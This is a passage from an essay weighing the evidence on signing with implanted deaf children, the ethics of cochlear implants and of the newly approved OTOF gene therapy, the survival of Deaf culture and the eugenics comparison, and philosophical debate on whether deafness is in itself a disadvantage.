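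The more damaging objection is that how well children learned to speak may have determined who signed. Carol Katarsky, a mother in Philadelphia, told Samuels that she had struggled to learn to sign, and that her son stopped signing within months of getting his implants, so she stopped too. If he had failed to talk, she might well have kept signing. If many families behave like this, the children who remain in the long-term signing group are mainly those who struggle with speech, much as those who remained in oral programs in the 1980s were probably mainly those who did well. In a passage that DeLuzio quotes, Geers and her colleagues acknowledged that some families may have kept signing "because their child was slow to develop speech perception abilities".

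In their favor, the three groups had similar backgrounds, hearing and language before surgery. The children who signed only briefly also ended up with weaker English than those who had never signed, which would be unexpected if families like Katarsky's were the whole explanation. But a family that began with speech alone and took up signs when speech failed could no longer count as one that never signed, so the best-performing group had probably lost some of its weakest speakers.

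Hall and colleagues point out that even among the children who had never seen signs, 49% scored below the 16th percentile in English between the ages of five and eight, about three times the expected share. Their scores looked much more normal by the end of elementary school. But a child who catches up at ten has still lacked a firm grasp of any language during the best years for learning a first one.

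Geers defended the study as a test of what hearing parents actually do. She told Samuels that advocates had said any signing would help a child learn to talk, but "it just didn't come out that way in practice." This is a fair reply to people who promise parents that a few signs will improve speech, but it doesn't show what would happen if a family learned to sign well.

Studies that measure signing more carefully tend to favor it. *Learning a Sign Language Does Not Hinder Acquisition of a Spoken Language* (Pontecorvo, Higgins and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the hearing parents of 56 deaf and hard of hearing children under five, nearly half of them with implants, about which signs and English words their child could produce. Children who knew more signs also knew more English words, even after the researchers accounted for age and degree of hearing loss. Very few of the best signers had the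 smallest English vocabularies, contrary to what we would expect if signing crowded out speech.

This doesn't prove that signing helps speech, because a quick child with attentive parents will probably learn more of both languages. At least 44 of the 56 families included a parent with a college degree, and the researchers recruited partly through programs that teach ASL. They also report that the children's combined vocabularies matched those of hearing children, but they gave a child two points for knowing both the sign and the word for "milk".

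*Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation* (Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux, 2024) compared two groups of French-speaking children with implants, aged five to seven: those whose hearing parents had signed with them and those who had never seen signs. The children were matched for age, sex and family income and education. Those who had seen signs did better on spoken language and on remembering speech sounds, even if the signing had been brief, and those with the longest exposure did about as well as hearing children. Despite the matching, hearing parents who sign are an unusual group. Children with deaf parents avoid the problem of clumsy signing, and *Spoken English Language Development in Native Signing Children With Cochlear Implants* (Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler, 2014) found that five of them spoke English about as well as hearing children. With so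 few children, this shows only that fluent signing and good speech are compatible.

However, *How Effective Is Auditory–Verbal Therapy (AVT) for Building Language Development* describes a Danish comparison in which 36 children who had intensive training in listening and speaking did better on all three language tests than 94 who had the standard program. Every parent in the intensive program took part in the sessions, compared with 44% in the standard one, so the parents' involvement may explain much of the difference. In *Spoken language development in children with cochlear implants exposed to Sign Language*, Costa, Ulbricht and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven studies of 373 children, the newest by Geers, and concluded that nobody can yet say whether signing helps or hinders speech.

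The visual takeover theory now has little support. Nobody has shown that fluent signing harms speech, though clumsy signing that takes up time may do some harm. Parents don't need to wait for researchers to settle this, because not signing carries the worse risk. If signing does slow a child's speech, she talks somewhat less clearly, whereas a child whose parents don't sign and whose implant works poorly may have no full language at all. Nobody can reliably predict in the first year which children will do poorly with an implant. Signing protects against this risk, although it is demanding for parents who must learn a new language while looking after a baby.

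Many parents of children with cochlear implants come to accept signing. In *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, an Australian study, most parents had expected that their child wouldn't need signs, yet 19 of the 27 parents interviewed were using some. In surveys reported in *Children with cochlear implants* (Christiansen and Leigh, 2004), parents supported signing both before and after surgery, and most wished their child had received the implant sooner. These parents evidently saw no conflict between signing and implants.

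### Should surgeons operate at all?

Lane continued the case against surgery with Benjamin Bahan, a Deaf scholar of ASL, in a 1998 paper addressed to ear surgeons. They argued that signing Deaf people are an ethnic minority, and that a child born deaf belongs with them because her body suits her to their language. Since belonging to a minority is not an illness, they considered the child healthy, and said surgeons shouldn't put her through an operation with risks and unproven benefits to make her more like the majority. Lane and Bahan also objected that implants threaten Deaf culture, but that objection concerns the culture's interests rather than the child's.

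Part of this argument is weaker now because early implants help most children learn to speak, and many of these children grow up mainly among speakers. Being born deaf therefore no longer predicts as well which community a child will join. Critics also reply that a newborn has no language or customs yet, only a physical trait that she shares with Deaf people. They reject the comparison with ethnic minorities because ending racism would remove any disadvantage of being Black, but ending prejudice against deaf people wouldn't let a deaf child hear music. Lane and Bahan would answer that not hearing music is a loss only by hearing people's standards, a disagreement that better implants can't settle.

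In *Letting the Deaf Be Deaf* (1997), the bioethicist Robert Crouch argued that parents who decline an implant give their deaf child access to a good life rather than shutting her out of one. He reasoned that she can join the Deaf community, which will give her a language, a history and friends, while a child with an implant spends years in speech training, may never speak well, and may miss the chance to become a fluent signer.

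Crouch was right that life in a signing community can be good, but his argument is strongest if families have to choose between the implant and signing. The Australian parents found that they didn't have to choose, so his reasons now support signing more strongly than they support refusing surgery. His reasons also apply mainly to families who can offer a child that community, as Peter and Nita Artinian could by raising Heather in fluent ASL from birth. A hearing couple who turn down an implant and never learn to sign would leave their child with neither speech nor that community.

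Bonnie Tucker, a law professor who had been deaf since early childhood, took the opposite side in *Deaf Culture, Cochlear Implants, and Elective Disability* (1998). She argued that interpreters and special schools cost the public a great deal, and that if an implant could remove most of the need for them, someone who refuses it has chosen to remain disabled. Tucker accepted that people are free to refuse, but denied that they could then expect others to pay for the consequences.

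Tucker's argument depends on how well implants work. Many people with implants still need captions or an interpreter in a lecture hall, and adults who have been deaf from birth can expect little benefit from surgery. The argument also treats parents' choices as the child's. A girl whose parents declined an implant when she was one didn't make that choice, and it would be harsh to refuse her an interpreter because of it. Most countries also don't withdraw support from people who refuse other operations. If implants worked perfectly and an adult turned one down, Tucker could fairly ask who should pay for accommodations. But even a good answer wouldn't show that the adult had made a mistake, since people are often willing to pay for things they value.

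*Do You Hear the People Sing*, an American law article, proposes another remedy, letting deaf children sue parents who declined an implant. This would at least make the parents answer for their own decision. But a court would have to assume that the child had suffered a loss, which people who hold the cultural view deny.

Many hearing parents rely on the simpler claim that parents may raise a child in their own language. Geers told Samuels that it is understandable for parents to "want you to join their society". Nobody criticizes a Portuguese couple for speaking Portuguese to their baby, but that baby can hear them. A right to pass on one's language is of little use if the child can't take the language in, and even with an implant a deaf child may take in only part of it.

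The same principle would protect Peter and Nita Artinian, whose language was ASL. Their position was stronger in that Heather could see everything they signed, but weaker in that a child who grows up signing without an implant will find speech much harder to learn later. A hearing child of deaf parents can pick up speech from neighbors and grandparents, but Heather couldn't. Someone who thinks hearing parents may choose for their child but deaf parents may not has to explain the difference, and "because speech is better" assumes the point in dispute.

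Evidence has narrowed the dispute considerably since 1991. Implants work well for many children born deaf and poorly for some. Hardly anyone would defend the surgery if it did nothing for these children, and Crouch would have lost much of his case if it worked perfectly for all of them. Parents therefore have to answer two questions that they can't settle with surgical results: how much they would give up for a good chance of easy speech, and whether a child who signs and doesn't hear is missing something she needs.

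### How implanted people describe themselves

Lane's task force worried in 1991 that nobody had studied how implanted children would fit into the Deaf community as adults. For *Growing Up With a Cochlear Implant* (2012), Spencer, Tomblin and Gantz questioned 41 of the 61 eligible young people who had been among the first children to receive implants in a large American research program. Most described a dual identity and said they were as comfortable with Deaf people as with hearing people, and they rated their quality of life as high. Wald and Knutson (2000) had similarly found that deaf teenagers with and without implants favored a bicultural identity, though those with implants were more likely to also identify with hearing people.

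These people had surgery later than children do now, and many had gone to schools that used signs. Someone who received two implants at ten months and has never met a signer may see herself differently. Grace Kowal, one of the children in Geers's study, received her implant at 11 months, after her mother had begun signing with her. At 15 she spoke as well as her hearing classmates, and she said her oral school had taught her that it was normal not to hear as well as her peers. She also hoped the study wouldn't discourage parents from signing.

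The National Deaf Children's Society reports that a very small number of young people choose to stop using their implants. Both they and the many more who continue can compare hearing through an implant with not hearing at all, which the deaf adults who declined implants in 1991 could not do. The fact that most continue is some evidence that they prefer hearing, but after a childhood spent listening, their friendships and jobs may depend on it. It is also weak evidence of what someone who grew up signing would want.

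Heather Artinian went on to Georgetown University, where she gave a talk in 2013 called "Not the Hearing or Deaf World". She could speak and sign, and said she lived in the "Heather World". When she asked to hear at age five, her parents feared that an implant would make her less Deaf, but as an adult she wore one and still belonged among Deaf people.

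## Would gene therapy end Deaf culture, and would that be a wrong?

A child with a cochlear implant is still deaf whenever she takes the processor off, which is one reason many people with implants are also part of the Deaf community. On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved the first gene therapy for deafness, which lets some deaf people hear without a device. The American company Regeneron makes the treatment, Otarmeni, for people whose deafness comes from variants in one gene, OTOF.

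### How Otarmeni works

The inner hair cells of the cochlea turn sound into electrical signals and pass them to the auditory nerve by releasing a chemical messenger. The OTOF gene carries the instructions for making otoferlin, a protein the cells need to release that messenger. A child who inherits two faulty copies of the gene has hair cells that respond to sound but can't pass the signal on.

Otarmeni uses modified viruses to give these cells a working copy of OTOF. Schott, Morgan and Schambach (2026) explain in *Sound effects* that the gene is too long to fit inside one such virus, so Otarmeni's makers put each half into a separate one. A hair cell that takes in both halves can join them and start making otoferlin. The viruses also enter other cells in the cochlea, so the makers added a genetic switch that works only in hair cells. A surgeon infuses a single dose into each ear.

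Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* points out that the treatment does not change the child's own DNA. A treated girl could therefore still pass her OTOF variants on to her children.

### What the trial showed

Regeneron's trial included 24 children between 10 months and 16 years old, all with severe-to-profound or profound deafness. Every child received the therapy, so the researchers compared the results with what usually happens to people with this kind of deafness. According to the FDA, hearing improved in 80% of the 20 children whose results the researchers could assess.

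The lack of a control group does little to weaken that result, because this kind of deafness doesn't get better by itself. It matters more for speech, which many parents care about most. Children who can hear a little learn more words every year anyway, so it is hard to tell how much a treatment has added. The FDA gave Otarmeni accelerated approval, and may later require evidence that the improvement lasts and that it helps children's speech and quality of life.

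The published results cover 12 of the children. Eleven improved, nine of them enough that they no longer needed an implant, and three reached normal hearing within six months. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that after longer follow-up, 42% had normal hearing and could hear whispers. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction* describes a separate trial in which 38 of 42 participants recovered some hearing. Researchers followed the participants, the oldest of whom was 32, for up to two and a half years.

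Nobody yet knows whether children who receive gene therapy will talk better than children with implants. *OTOF Gene Therapy* calls for researchers to compare the two treatments, especially in background noise, where implants work poorly. One way is to compare the two ears of one person. The Daily Moth's *New type of gene therapy could be "gateway" to treat deafness* describes a girl in China, Yiyi, who has an implant in one ear and received gene therapy in the other.

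### Fifty babies a year

Only about 50 babies born in the United States each year have OTOF deafness, while at least 7,000 have some detectable hearing loss. Even if all their families chose Otarmeni and it always worked, few Deaf schools would lose more than an occasional pupil. Most hearing parents of severely or profoundly deaf children already choose implants, so many children with OTOF deafness would have grown up speaking anyway.

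A successful therapy for GJB2 deafness would affect far more people, because GJB2 is the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. It causes about half of all recessive deafness without other symptoms, according to The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial* (2026). Gallaudet University reports that doctors treated the first child in a GJB2 trial in August 2026. Sensorion, a French company, had dropped its own OTOF therapy in June because of competition from Regeneron (Jensen, 2026, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). It now has permission to test a GJB2 therapy in France and hopes to treat its first patient by early 2027.

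Deafness caused by GJB2 variants may be harder to treat than OTOF deafness. In OTOF deafness, the cochlea stays intact even into adulthood, but according to Schott and colleagues, GJB2 variants lead to the loss of cells, so fewer may be left to repair.

If gene therapy does work, the Deaf community would probably lose few children from Deaf families. When both partners have GJB2 deafness, all their children are deaf, so some of the families that pass signing from parent to child have this form of deafness. These families have the least reason to want the therapy, and its availability would not stop them from having deaf children. The community would mainly lose deaf children born to hearing parents, the group that most of its members have always come from.

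Teresa Blankmeyer Burke, a Deaf philosopher at Gallaudet, told The Daily Moth that Deaf families would probably continue, then asked, "But what about people like me? My family is all hearing." She expected gene therapy to take 40 or 50 years to have a real effect on the number of deaf children. She worried that too few signers would then remain to keep up schools and public services. She said vaccines and implants had already reduced the number of Deaf schools.

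Gene therapy is unlikely to end deafness altogether. The National Deaf Children's Society's *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024) attributes only about half of deafness to genes. More than 150 genes are involved, and each may need its own therapy. The more serious possibility is that deafness persists but Deaf communities become too small to sustain themselves, first in rich countries.

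### How Deaf organizations and doctors responded

Two weeks after the approval, the National Association of the Deaf took the strictest position of any major organization. In *Standing Our Ground* (2026), it accepted gene therapy for serious and life-threatening conditions but said it "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status or eliminate Deaf identity". It wanted governments and companies to spend the money on education, jobs and access instead, and wanted Deaf people involved in genetic research from the start.

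The association had accepted in 2000 that parents may choose implants, so this position is closer to its earlier opposition to implants for children. It also called informed choice "essential" and complained that families mostly hear the medical side. It did not explain what should happen when parents have met Deaf adults, learned about signing, and still want the therapy.

Gallaudet University was more cautious. The day after the approval, its panel of experts on gene editing acknowledged that some deaf people would welcome the treatment and others would feel grief or resistance. The university called all these responses "legitimate" and asked that families decide freely and with full information. In November it affirmed that Deaf lives are not deficits to be corrected and that it respects every family's right to choose. The university plans a nationwide survey. Until somebody does one,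 the association's statement is good evidence of what its leaders think but weaker evidence of what most deaf Americans think.

In Britain the argument had begun two years earlier, over Opal Sandy, a toddler who received gene therapy in a trial. CBS News' *Toddler born deaf can hear after gene therapy trial breakthrough* quotes her parents, who found it "absolutely mind-blowing" to see her hear. The British Deaf Association replied that deaf children are not broken and need access to sign language most of all. It asked for a detailed discussion, with Deaf people at the center, before doctors offered such treatments widely, rather than a ban. The National Deaf Children's Society also does not regard deafness as an illness or a disability in itself, but it promised to help parents get the therapy where it is clinically appropriate.

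Doctors and researchers who work on these therapies also leave the decision to families. *International expert consensus on gene therapy for hereditary hearing loss*, by Fan, Gao and colleagues, reports that all 44 experts who voted agreed that patients or their guardians must fully understand the benefits and risks and sign a consent form. Almost everyone apart from the National Association of the Deaf therefore accepts that informed parents may choose the therapy, and even the association does not ask for a law against it. The disagreement is mostly about what parents need to hear before they count as informed.

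### Can harmless choices add up to the end of a culture?

Robert Sparrow, a hearing philosopher in Australia, worked out the argument about cultural survival before any gene therapy for deafness existed. In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), he imagined a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing. He argued that hearing parents may use it because parents may bring a child up in their own culture, and that Deaf parents may decline it for the same reason. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and nearly all of those parents would choose it.

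The community would then shrink and offer its members less. Suppose a city has 400 signers, enough for a club, a theater group and a class of deaf children. If the number falls to 100, the theater group folds, and at 40 the class closes. A Deaf couple who would have liked their daughter to grow up among signers now expects her to be the only one in her school, so they may choose a cochlear implant for her too. Deaf culture could disappear this way even though each family acted reasonably.

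In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow uses "ethnocide" to mean the destruction of a people's culture. He imagines a government giving every child of a persecuted minority a Babel fish, the creature in Douglas Adams's novels that sits in the ear and translates any language. The children would get better jobs, but most would stop using their parents' language and few would teach it to their own children. The minority might reasonably see this as an attack, even if everyone involved meant well.

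Sparrow admits that deaf children differ from these children in three ways: implants work much less well than the fish, deafness is arguably a fault in the body as well as a mark of membership, and most deaf children are born to parents outside the culture. Gene therapy has begun to remove the first difference, at least for children who can now hear whispers. Sparrow had also warned that the truce over implants was fragile because it depended on implanted children still needing to sign. A child with normal hearing may not need to sign.

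The third difference weakens his analogy more. The minority's children already belong to it through their families, so the fish draws them away from their parents, whereas Otarmeni usually makes it easier for a child to talk to her parents. The comparison with forced assimilation fits much better where officials pressure Deaf parents to have a deaf child treated.

Another step in Sparrow's argument is doubtful. He reasons that Deaf adults who would refuse hearing for themselves should also think children are better off in Deaf culture, since their reasons "should generalise". But a Deaf woman of forty may refuse because her marriage, friendships and work all depend on signing, and a newborn has no such ties. She could consistently want to stay deaf and think that a hearing couple should accept treatment for their baby. She might also want Deaf culture to survive without thinking that anyone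 else's child has to be deaf for its sake.

### Does anyone owe the culture new members?

In *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, Levy (2007) replied to Sparrow that parents have a stronger claim than a culture to decide how a child grows up. He thought that if Deaf culture disappeared because of implants, it would be "in some ways sad" but not tragic, since children who might have joined it would have more choices elsewhere.

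Levy is right that a culture has no claim on a baby. The baby has not joined or promised anything, and keeping her deaf so that other people have someone to sign with would use her for their benefit. When young people leave a Gaelic-speaking island for Glasgow, the language suffers, but few would say they wrong it by going. Sparrow mostly accepts this. He leaves the choice to parents and concedes that such technology casts doubt on the idea that Deaf culture is a deaf child's birthright.

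But this leaves out the people who already sign. A Deaf man who is 25 today may need an interpreter at the hospital in 2070 and a nursing home where someone can sign with him. If far fewer people sign by then, there may be no interpreters to book. He would be worse off because of choices other people were entitled to make. Sparrow also asks whether it would matter if a culture disappeared without leaving any member worse off, but Deaf culture is unlikely to end that way.

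Governments could prevent much of this harm without any child remaining deaf, by continuing to train interpreters and keeping small signing schools open even as the cost per person rises. That would protect the man's access to medical care, but it couldn't give him a crowded club, a wide choice of partners or a new generation of poets. He would have lost something he values, even though nobody had made a mistake or broken a promise to him. Even if the children who hear are doing well, it would be wrong to tell him that he had lost nothing.

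### Are public money and medical advice neutral?

Sparrow mainly criticizes governments. Parents choose for one child, he argues, but a government that pays to develop the technology takes sides between two groups of citizens. Deaf people could lose their culture if the research succeeds, while hearing culture faces no threat if it fails. He concludes that there is a case, though not yet a decisive one, against public funding of research on implants for children born deaf. Levy answers that refusing to fund the research would also take sides, since it would deny hearing parents the means to share their culture with their children.

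Sparrow's principle is hard to apply. Governments paid for rubella vaccination, which prevents many babies from being born deaf, and hardly anyone thinks they should have stopped. He could answer that the vaccine also prevents heart defects and blindness, whereas he objects only to research intended to move people from one culture to another. But most researchers would say they intend to help children hear, and the two sides disagree about whether that amounts to moving them between cultures.

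The argument also comes somewhat late for OTOF, because the FDA has already approved Regeneron's gene therapy, Otarmeni. The agency helped by granting the company a priority voucher and approving the drug 61 days after it applied. Regeneron plans to provide Otarmeni for free in the United States.

Sparrow's criticism is more convincing against a government that pays for ear surgery but not for signing lessons, because such a government does favor one way of life. The British Deaf Association complained in 2024 that no government money was available to help families of deaf children learn to sign. Paying for both surgery and lessons would correct this, and would be much easier to defend than paying for neither.

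Some evidence also supports the complaint about medical advice. Fan and colleagues' consensus has 30 statements on topics such as antibiotics, scans and speech therapy after surgery, and none mentions sign language or Deaf people. Surgeons may reply that guidance on an operation has to be about the operation, but one statement covers what families should be told to expect. A family that hears only about risks to the ear may reasonably assume that treatment is the only good option.

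Leaving out signing is also bad medical advice. Some newborn screening programs test whether the outer hair cells respond to sound, and in babies with OTOF deafness those cells often work normally. Such a baby can pass the test, and her parents may talk to her for months before anyone realizes she can't hear them. The youngest child in Regeneron's trial was 10 months old, and the treatment didn't improve hearing in one child in five. As with implants, a family that signs from the day of diagnosis protects the child against language deprivation, whether or not the treatment works.

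### Is it eugenics?

The National Association of the Deaf warns that targeting deafness for elimination has "a chilling resonance" with the work of eugenicists, who tried to improve human populations by controlling who had children. Deaf people have good reason to be sensitive about eugenics. In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law making hereditary deafness one of the grounds for compulsory sterilization, and it went on to sterilize thousands of Deaf people. At a 2024 Gallaudet University panel, the historian Brian Greenwald said that Finland and Japan had also sterilized deaf people, and that Finland had forbidden them to marry.

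American policy was less direct. About 30 states passed sterilization laws, beginning with Indiana in 1907. Harry Laughlin, a prominent eugenicist, classed deaf people as "socially inadequate", but Greenwald said that no state named them in its law. Greenwald thought this might be because most deaf people worked, paid taxes and could argue their own case. Other eugenicists, like Bell, preferred to discourage deaf people from marrying each other.

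In the 1920s, according to Greenwald, even the National Association of the Deaf discouraged deaf people from marrying. Its current leaders have given nearly the opposite advice about whether the world should have fewer deaf people. The earlier leaders lived among hearing people who thought of deafness as a defect, and may have come to agree with them or hoped to avoid something worse. An observer in 1925 who took the association's official position as proof of what deaf people valued could easily have been misled.

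The comparison with eugenics holds in some respects. Eugenicists, like many doctors today, assumed that a world with fewer deaf people would be better, and said their policies were for deaf people's own good. In both cases, hearing experts made most of the decisions. Gallaudet University points out this pattern but says it does not equate today's researchers with those of the past.

The comparison to eugenics fails on the points that made eugenics so terrible. Nazi doctors sterilized people against their will. Surgeons give Otarmeni to a child at her parents' request and for her benefit, and she can still have children, deaf or hearing. Waters (2026), in *What If We Could Cure Genetic Disorders Without Destroying Embryos?*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly distinguishes medicine that restores from medicine that selects.

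Heritable gene editing would be closer to what eugenicists wanted. Burke (2015) emphasizes in *About Us, Without Us* that doctors would change the DNA of an embryo, and so of all its descendants. The United States and many other countries don't permit this in clinical use. The National Council on Disability, which advises the American government, warned that an unrestricted market in heritable editing could eradicate whole groups of disabled people without their consent (NCD, 2024). The National Deaf Children's Society opposes screening all adults for deafness genes because of a related fear, that society might stop tolerating deafness. Embryo selection raises the same worry, though parents make the choice.

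Pressure on parents could also bring gene therapy closer to eugenics, even if the technology stayed the same. Tucker argued that people who refuse a remedy such as an implant can't expect others to pay for the consequences, and the same argument would apply to Otarmeni. If school districts refused interpreters to deaf children whose parents had turned down a free treatment, many parents who would rather say no would sign the consent form, even though it would still describe their choice as free.

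## Is it worse to be deaf than to hear?

Parents deciding about an implant or gene therapy usually want to know whether their child would be worse off deaf. Many hearing people would say yes without hesitation. If asked why, they might say that ears are supposed to hear, or that deaf people have a harder time than others. Both can be true without deafness being bad in itself.

### Three claims about deafness

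People who call deafness a misfortune may be making any of three claims. The first is that deaf people lack a biological function that humans normally have. The second is that deafness makes life harder in present societies, where nearly everyone talks. The third and strongest is that deafness makes life worse in itself, so deaf people would tend to have worse lives even if everyone treated them fairly.

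Hardly anyone disputes that deaf people lack a biological function, but lacking a function isn't always bad for a person. A man who has had a vasectomy, for example, is usually glad to have lost one. Cooper (2007), in *Can it be a good thing to be deaf?*, explains that a biological function may not benefit the person who has it, because natural selection favors whatever helps genes to spread. She suggests that some mental disorders are common because they once brought an evolutionary advantage, even though they are miserable to live with.

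Hardship in present societies doesn't prove the ambitious claim either. In Cooper's example, dyslexia harmed nobody before people invented writing. Similarly, a deaf girl and her hearing parents can't talk to each other because she can't hear and they can't sign, and a change on either side would solve the problem. Cooper thinks that when people blame the girl's ears, or her parents' ignorance of signing, they are really saying who ought to change.

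Hearing people aren't always the ones who ought to adapt. Cooper imagines a future in which implants work perfectly, surgery is safe and painless, and only one deaf signer is left in the world. She doubts that everyone else would have a duty to learn his language.

### How much harder is life now?

Deaf Americans are much less likely than hearing Americans to have a job. *Deaf People and Employment in the United States* (Garberoglio et al., 2019) reports that 53.3% of deaf people aged 25 to 64 were working in 2017, compared with 75.8% of hearing people. About 43% of deaf people were neither working nor looking for work, twice the share of hearing people. Deaf adults are also less likely to have a bachelor's degree. In 2015, about 18% had one, compared with about 33% of hearing adults.

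These figures come from a census survey that records whether someone is deaf or has serious difficulty hearing, but not whether they sign or how old they were when they lost their hearing. A welder who went deaf at 55 and retired early counts the same as a teacher who has signed since infancy. The deaf group is probably also older on average, which would lower its employment rate regardless of hearing.

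The experience of the welder, who went deaf, is a poor guide to that of the teacher, who was born deaf. Cooper accepts that going deaf is usually bad, but argues that a person deaf from birth has learned other ways of dealing with the world from the start, and so is not a hearing person with something missing.

In *Mental distress and quality of life in a deaf population* (2005), Fellinger and colleagues studied signers separately and found that members of the signing community in part of Austria reported more distress and a worse physical and psychological quality of life than the general population. The difference was less clear for social relationships. In a companion study two years later, hard of hearing people rated their relationships lower than the signers did. Apparently, someone with a fair amount of hearing can be lonelier than someone with no hearing who has people to sign with.

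Language at home seems to matter as well. Kushalnagar, Topolski, Schick and colleagues (2011) surveyed 230 deaf and hard of hearing young people in the United States, whose average age was 14. Those who said they understood their parents better also reported a better quality of life and fewer symptoms of depression. Happy teenagers may think better of their parents, so this doesn't prove that good communication made them happy. But the finding fits other evidence on what happens to deaf children who miss out on language.

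Deaf people have a harder time on average, including many who sign. None of these studies can separate the effects of not hearing from those of poor schooling, late exposure to language and employers who won't book an interpreter. To separate them, a researcher would need to study deaf people whose neighbors all signed.

### Martha's Vineyard

Such people once lived on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was common until the early twentieth century. In *Everyone here spoke sign language*, the anthropologist Groce (1985) estimates that one islander in 155 was born deaf in the nineteenth century, compared with one American in 5,728. Vineyard Gazette's *Expert Traces Vineyard Story of Deaf and Their Community* reports a rate of one in 125 for the island and one in 25 for the town of Chilmark.

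With so many deaf neighbors and relatives, hearing islanders learned to sign too. They also signed among themselves, for instance to talk between fishing boats. Deaf islanders farmed, fished and often married hearing people. When Groce asked about islanders who had been handicapped by deafness, one old woman corrected her, saying they had just been deaf.

Groce's evidence is limited because the last islander with the inherited deafness died in 1952. She had to rely heavily on what hearing people remembered decades later, and they may not have known what their deaf neighbors found difficult. The island was also less isolated than she thought. In *The historical demography of the Martha's Vineyard signing community*, Power and Meier (2024) argue that the signing community began in Chilmark in 1785, 93 years later than earlier scholars believed, and existed for only about 40 years before schooling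 connected it to deaf people on the mainland. Some of the deaf islanders' success may therefore have come from good schools for the deaf, as well as from neighbors who signed.

Even so, the island shows that some of the worst disadvantages of deafness can disappear without any change in people's hearing. A deaf man in Chilmark could gossip at the store, court a hearing woman and talk with her father without an interpreter.

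He still couldn't hear a shout from behind him or the surf on the rocks when fog hid the shore. He couldn't hear a fiddle or his wife singing. Signing in the dark was also awkward. Pierre Desloges, a deaf Parisian who defended signing in the eighteenth century, explained that one signer could shape the other's fingers into signs, but Cooper calls this cumbersome.

Technology has since dealt with much of this. Electric light lets people sign at night, and a fire alarm can flash or shake the bed. Deaf people can feel a drum through the floor, and many enjoy it, but neither signing nor devices like these can give them the sound of a fiddle. If deafness is worse in itself, it must be because of losses like this one and the warning sounds that technology still doesn't replace.

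Few places could copy Chilmark, where one resident in 25 was deaf and everyone had good reason to learn to sign. Where only one person in several thousand is deaf, most people could go years without meeting a signer. Even a fair country that provided interpreters and captions might not get everyone to sign, so its deaf citizens would still have fewer people to talk to. Cooper points out that few hearing people want to discuss the habits of the great crested newt, and even fewer signers do.

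### Barnes's mere difference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes accepts that disabled people lose out on some things but denies that this makes them worse off overall. She considers disability a mere difference. A passage quoted in *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?* describes this as something that makes a person physically unusual but "doesn't (by itself or automatically) make you worse off". Her opponents think disability is a bad difference, meaning that it would lower people's well-being even in a society that fully accommodated them.

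In *The Minority Body*, Barnes compares being disabled with being gay or being male. A gay man in the 1950s might have lost his job and his family's affection, but it would be a mistake to conclude that being gay in itself made his life worse. The comparison with being male shows that a trait can prevent someone from having something valuable and still be neutral overall. Men can't give birth, which many women count among the most important experiences of their lives, and men also die younger, but few people infer that it is worse to be a man.

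Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, rejects the view that injustice causes the disadvantages of disability, though the news site BioEdge attributes it to her. She has limited mobility and says she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting however well society treated her. So she can agree that a deaf person misses out on music in any society, but she denies that such losses generally make a person's life worse overall.

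Barnes's main reason for taking seriously the view that disability does not in itself make people worse off is that many disabled people hold it about themselves. People once wrongly dismissed what gay and transgender people said about their own lives, and did a good deal of damage. Barnes also cites research showing that nondisabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. Deaf people's reports may be unreliable in other ways, but a hearing person's sense that deafness is obviously bad is weak evidence against them.

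Andrić and Wündisch (2015), in *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?*, object to the view that disabilities are "about neutral" for well-being. Blindness, paralysis and deafness are so different that it would be surprising if all of them had almost no overall effect, and even a small systematic effect would refute the view. They add that many disabilities bring pain or an early death, which are bad on anyone's account. These objections are serious for a theory of disability in general, but less so for deafness, which doesn't hurt or by itself shorten life and could be neutral even if paralysis is not.

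Another of their objections applies more directly to deafness. A just society can't be defined as one in which deaf people are as well off as everyone else, because then the mere-difference view would be true by definition. Someone who holds the view has to say how much help justice requires, and then show that deaf people with that much help would do as well as others. Nobody has that evidence. Even Chilmark doesn't provide it, because its population could sign, which wouldn't be true of most just societies.

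The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that if deafness and blindness were each neutral, having both should be neutral too, yet almost everyone would expect a person who is both deaf and blind to have a harder life. He concludes that each is an obstacle by itself. David Wasserman and Adrienne Asch reply that a person with only one way to enjoy a good can still enjoy it fully, even if other people have several. Similarly, a person with one kidney usually lives as well as a person with two, although everyone needs at least one. But a person with one kidney has no spare, and a deaf woman whose sight starts to fail is likewise in much more trouble than a hearing woman would be. This is a real disadvantage of deafness, even if most deaf people never face it.

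### Kahane and Savulescu's reply, and Deaf gain

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who replied to Barnes, think disability tends to reduce a person's good options even without prejudice, and so tends to make life worse. Deafness is one of their examples. In a passage that Barnes quotes, they say a deaf person can't listen to classical music, "but a hearing person can learn sign language". A hearing person could even have her hearing removed if she wanted to.

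Barnes calls this simplistic and argues that more options don't always make a better life. Scrooge has far more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but nobody thinks Scrooge is better off. She also says that Kahane and Savulescu ignore "Deaf gain", the idea that Deaf people have valuable experiences of their own.

Her example of Scrooge shows that options don't guarantee well-being, but Kahane and Savulescu need to claim only that options tend to help. If Scrooge had Cratchit's character, his money would probably do him some good. Cooper takes a middle position. She thinks she benefits slightly from her university's sports center even if she never expects to go, because she might change her mind. By the same reasoning, a Deaf man who is perfectly happy among signers loses a little because he can't easily join people who don't sign.

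Deaf gain matters because the argument from options would be much weaker if deafness gave people as many options as it took away. The best experimental evidence for Deaf gain concerns attention to the edges of vision. Bavelier, Tomann, Hutton and colleagues (2000) scanned the brains of deaf and hearing people while they watched moving dots. A brain area that responds to motion was more active in people born deaf than in hearing people when they monitored the periphery, but the two groups were similar when they attended to the center.

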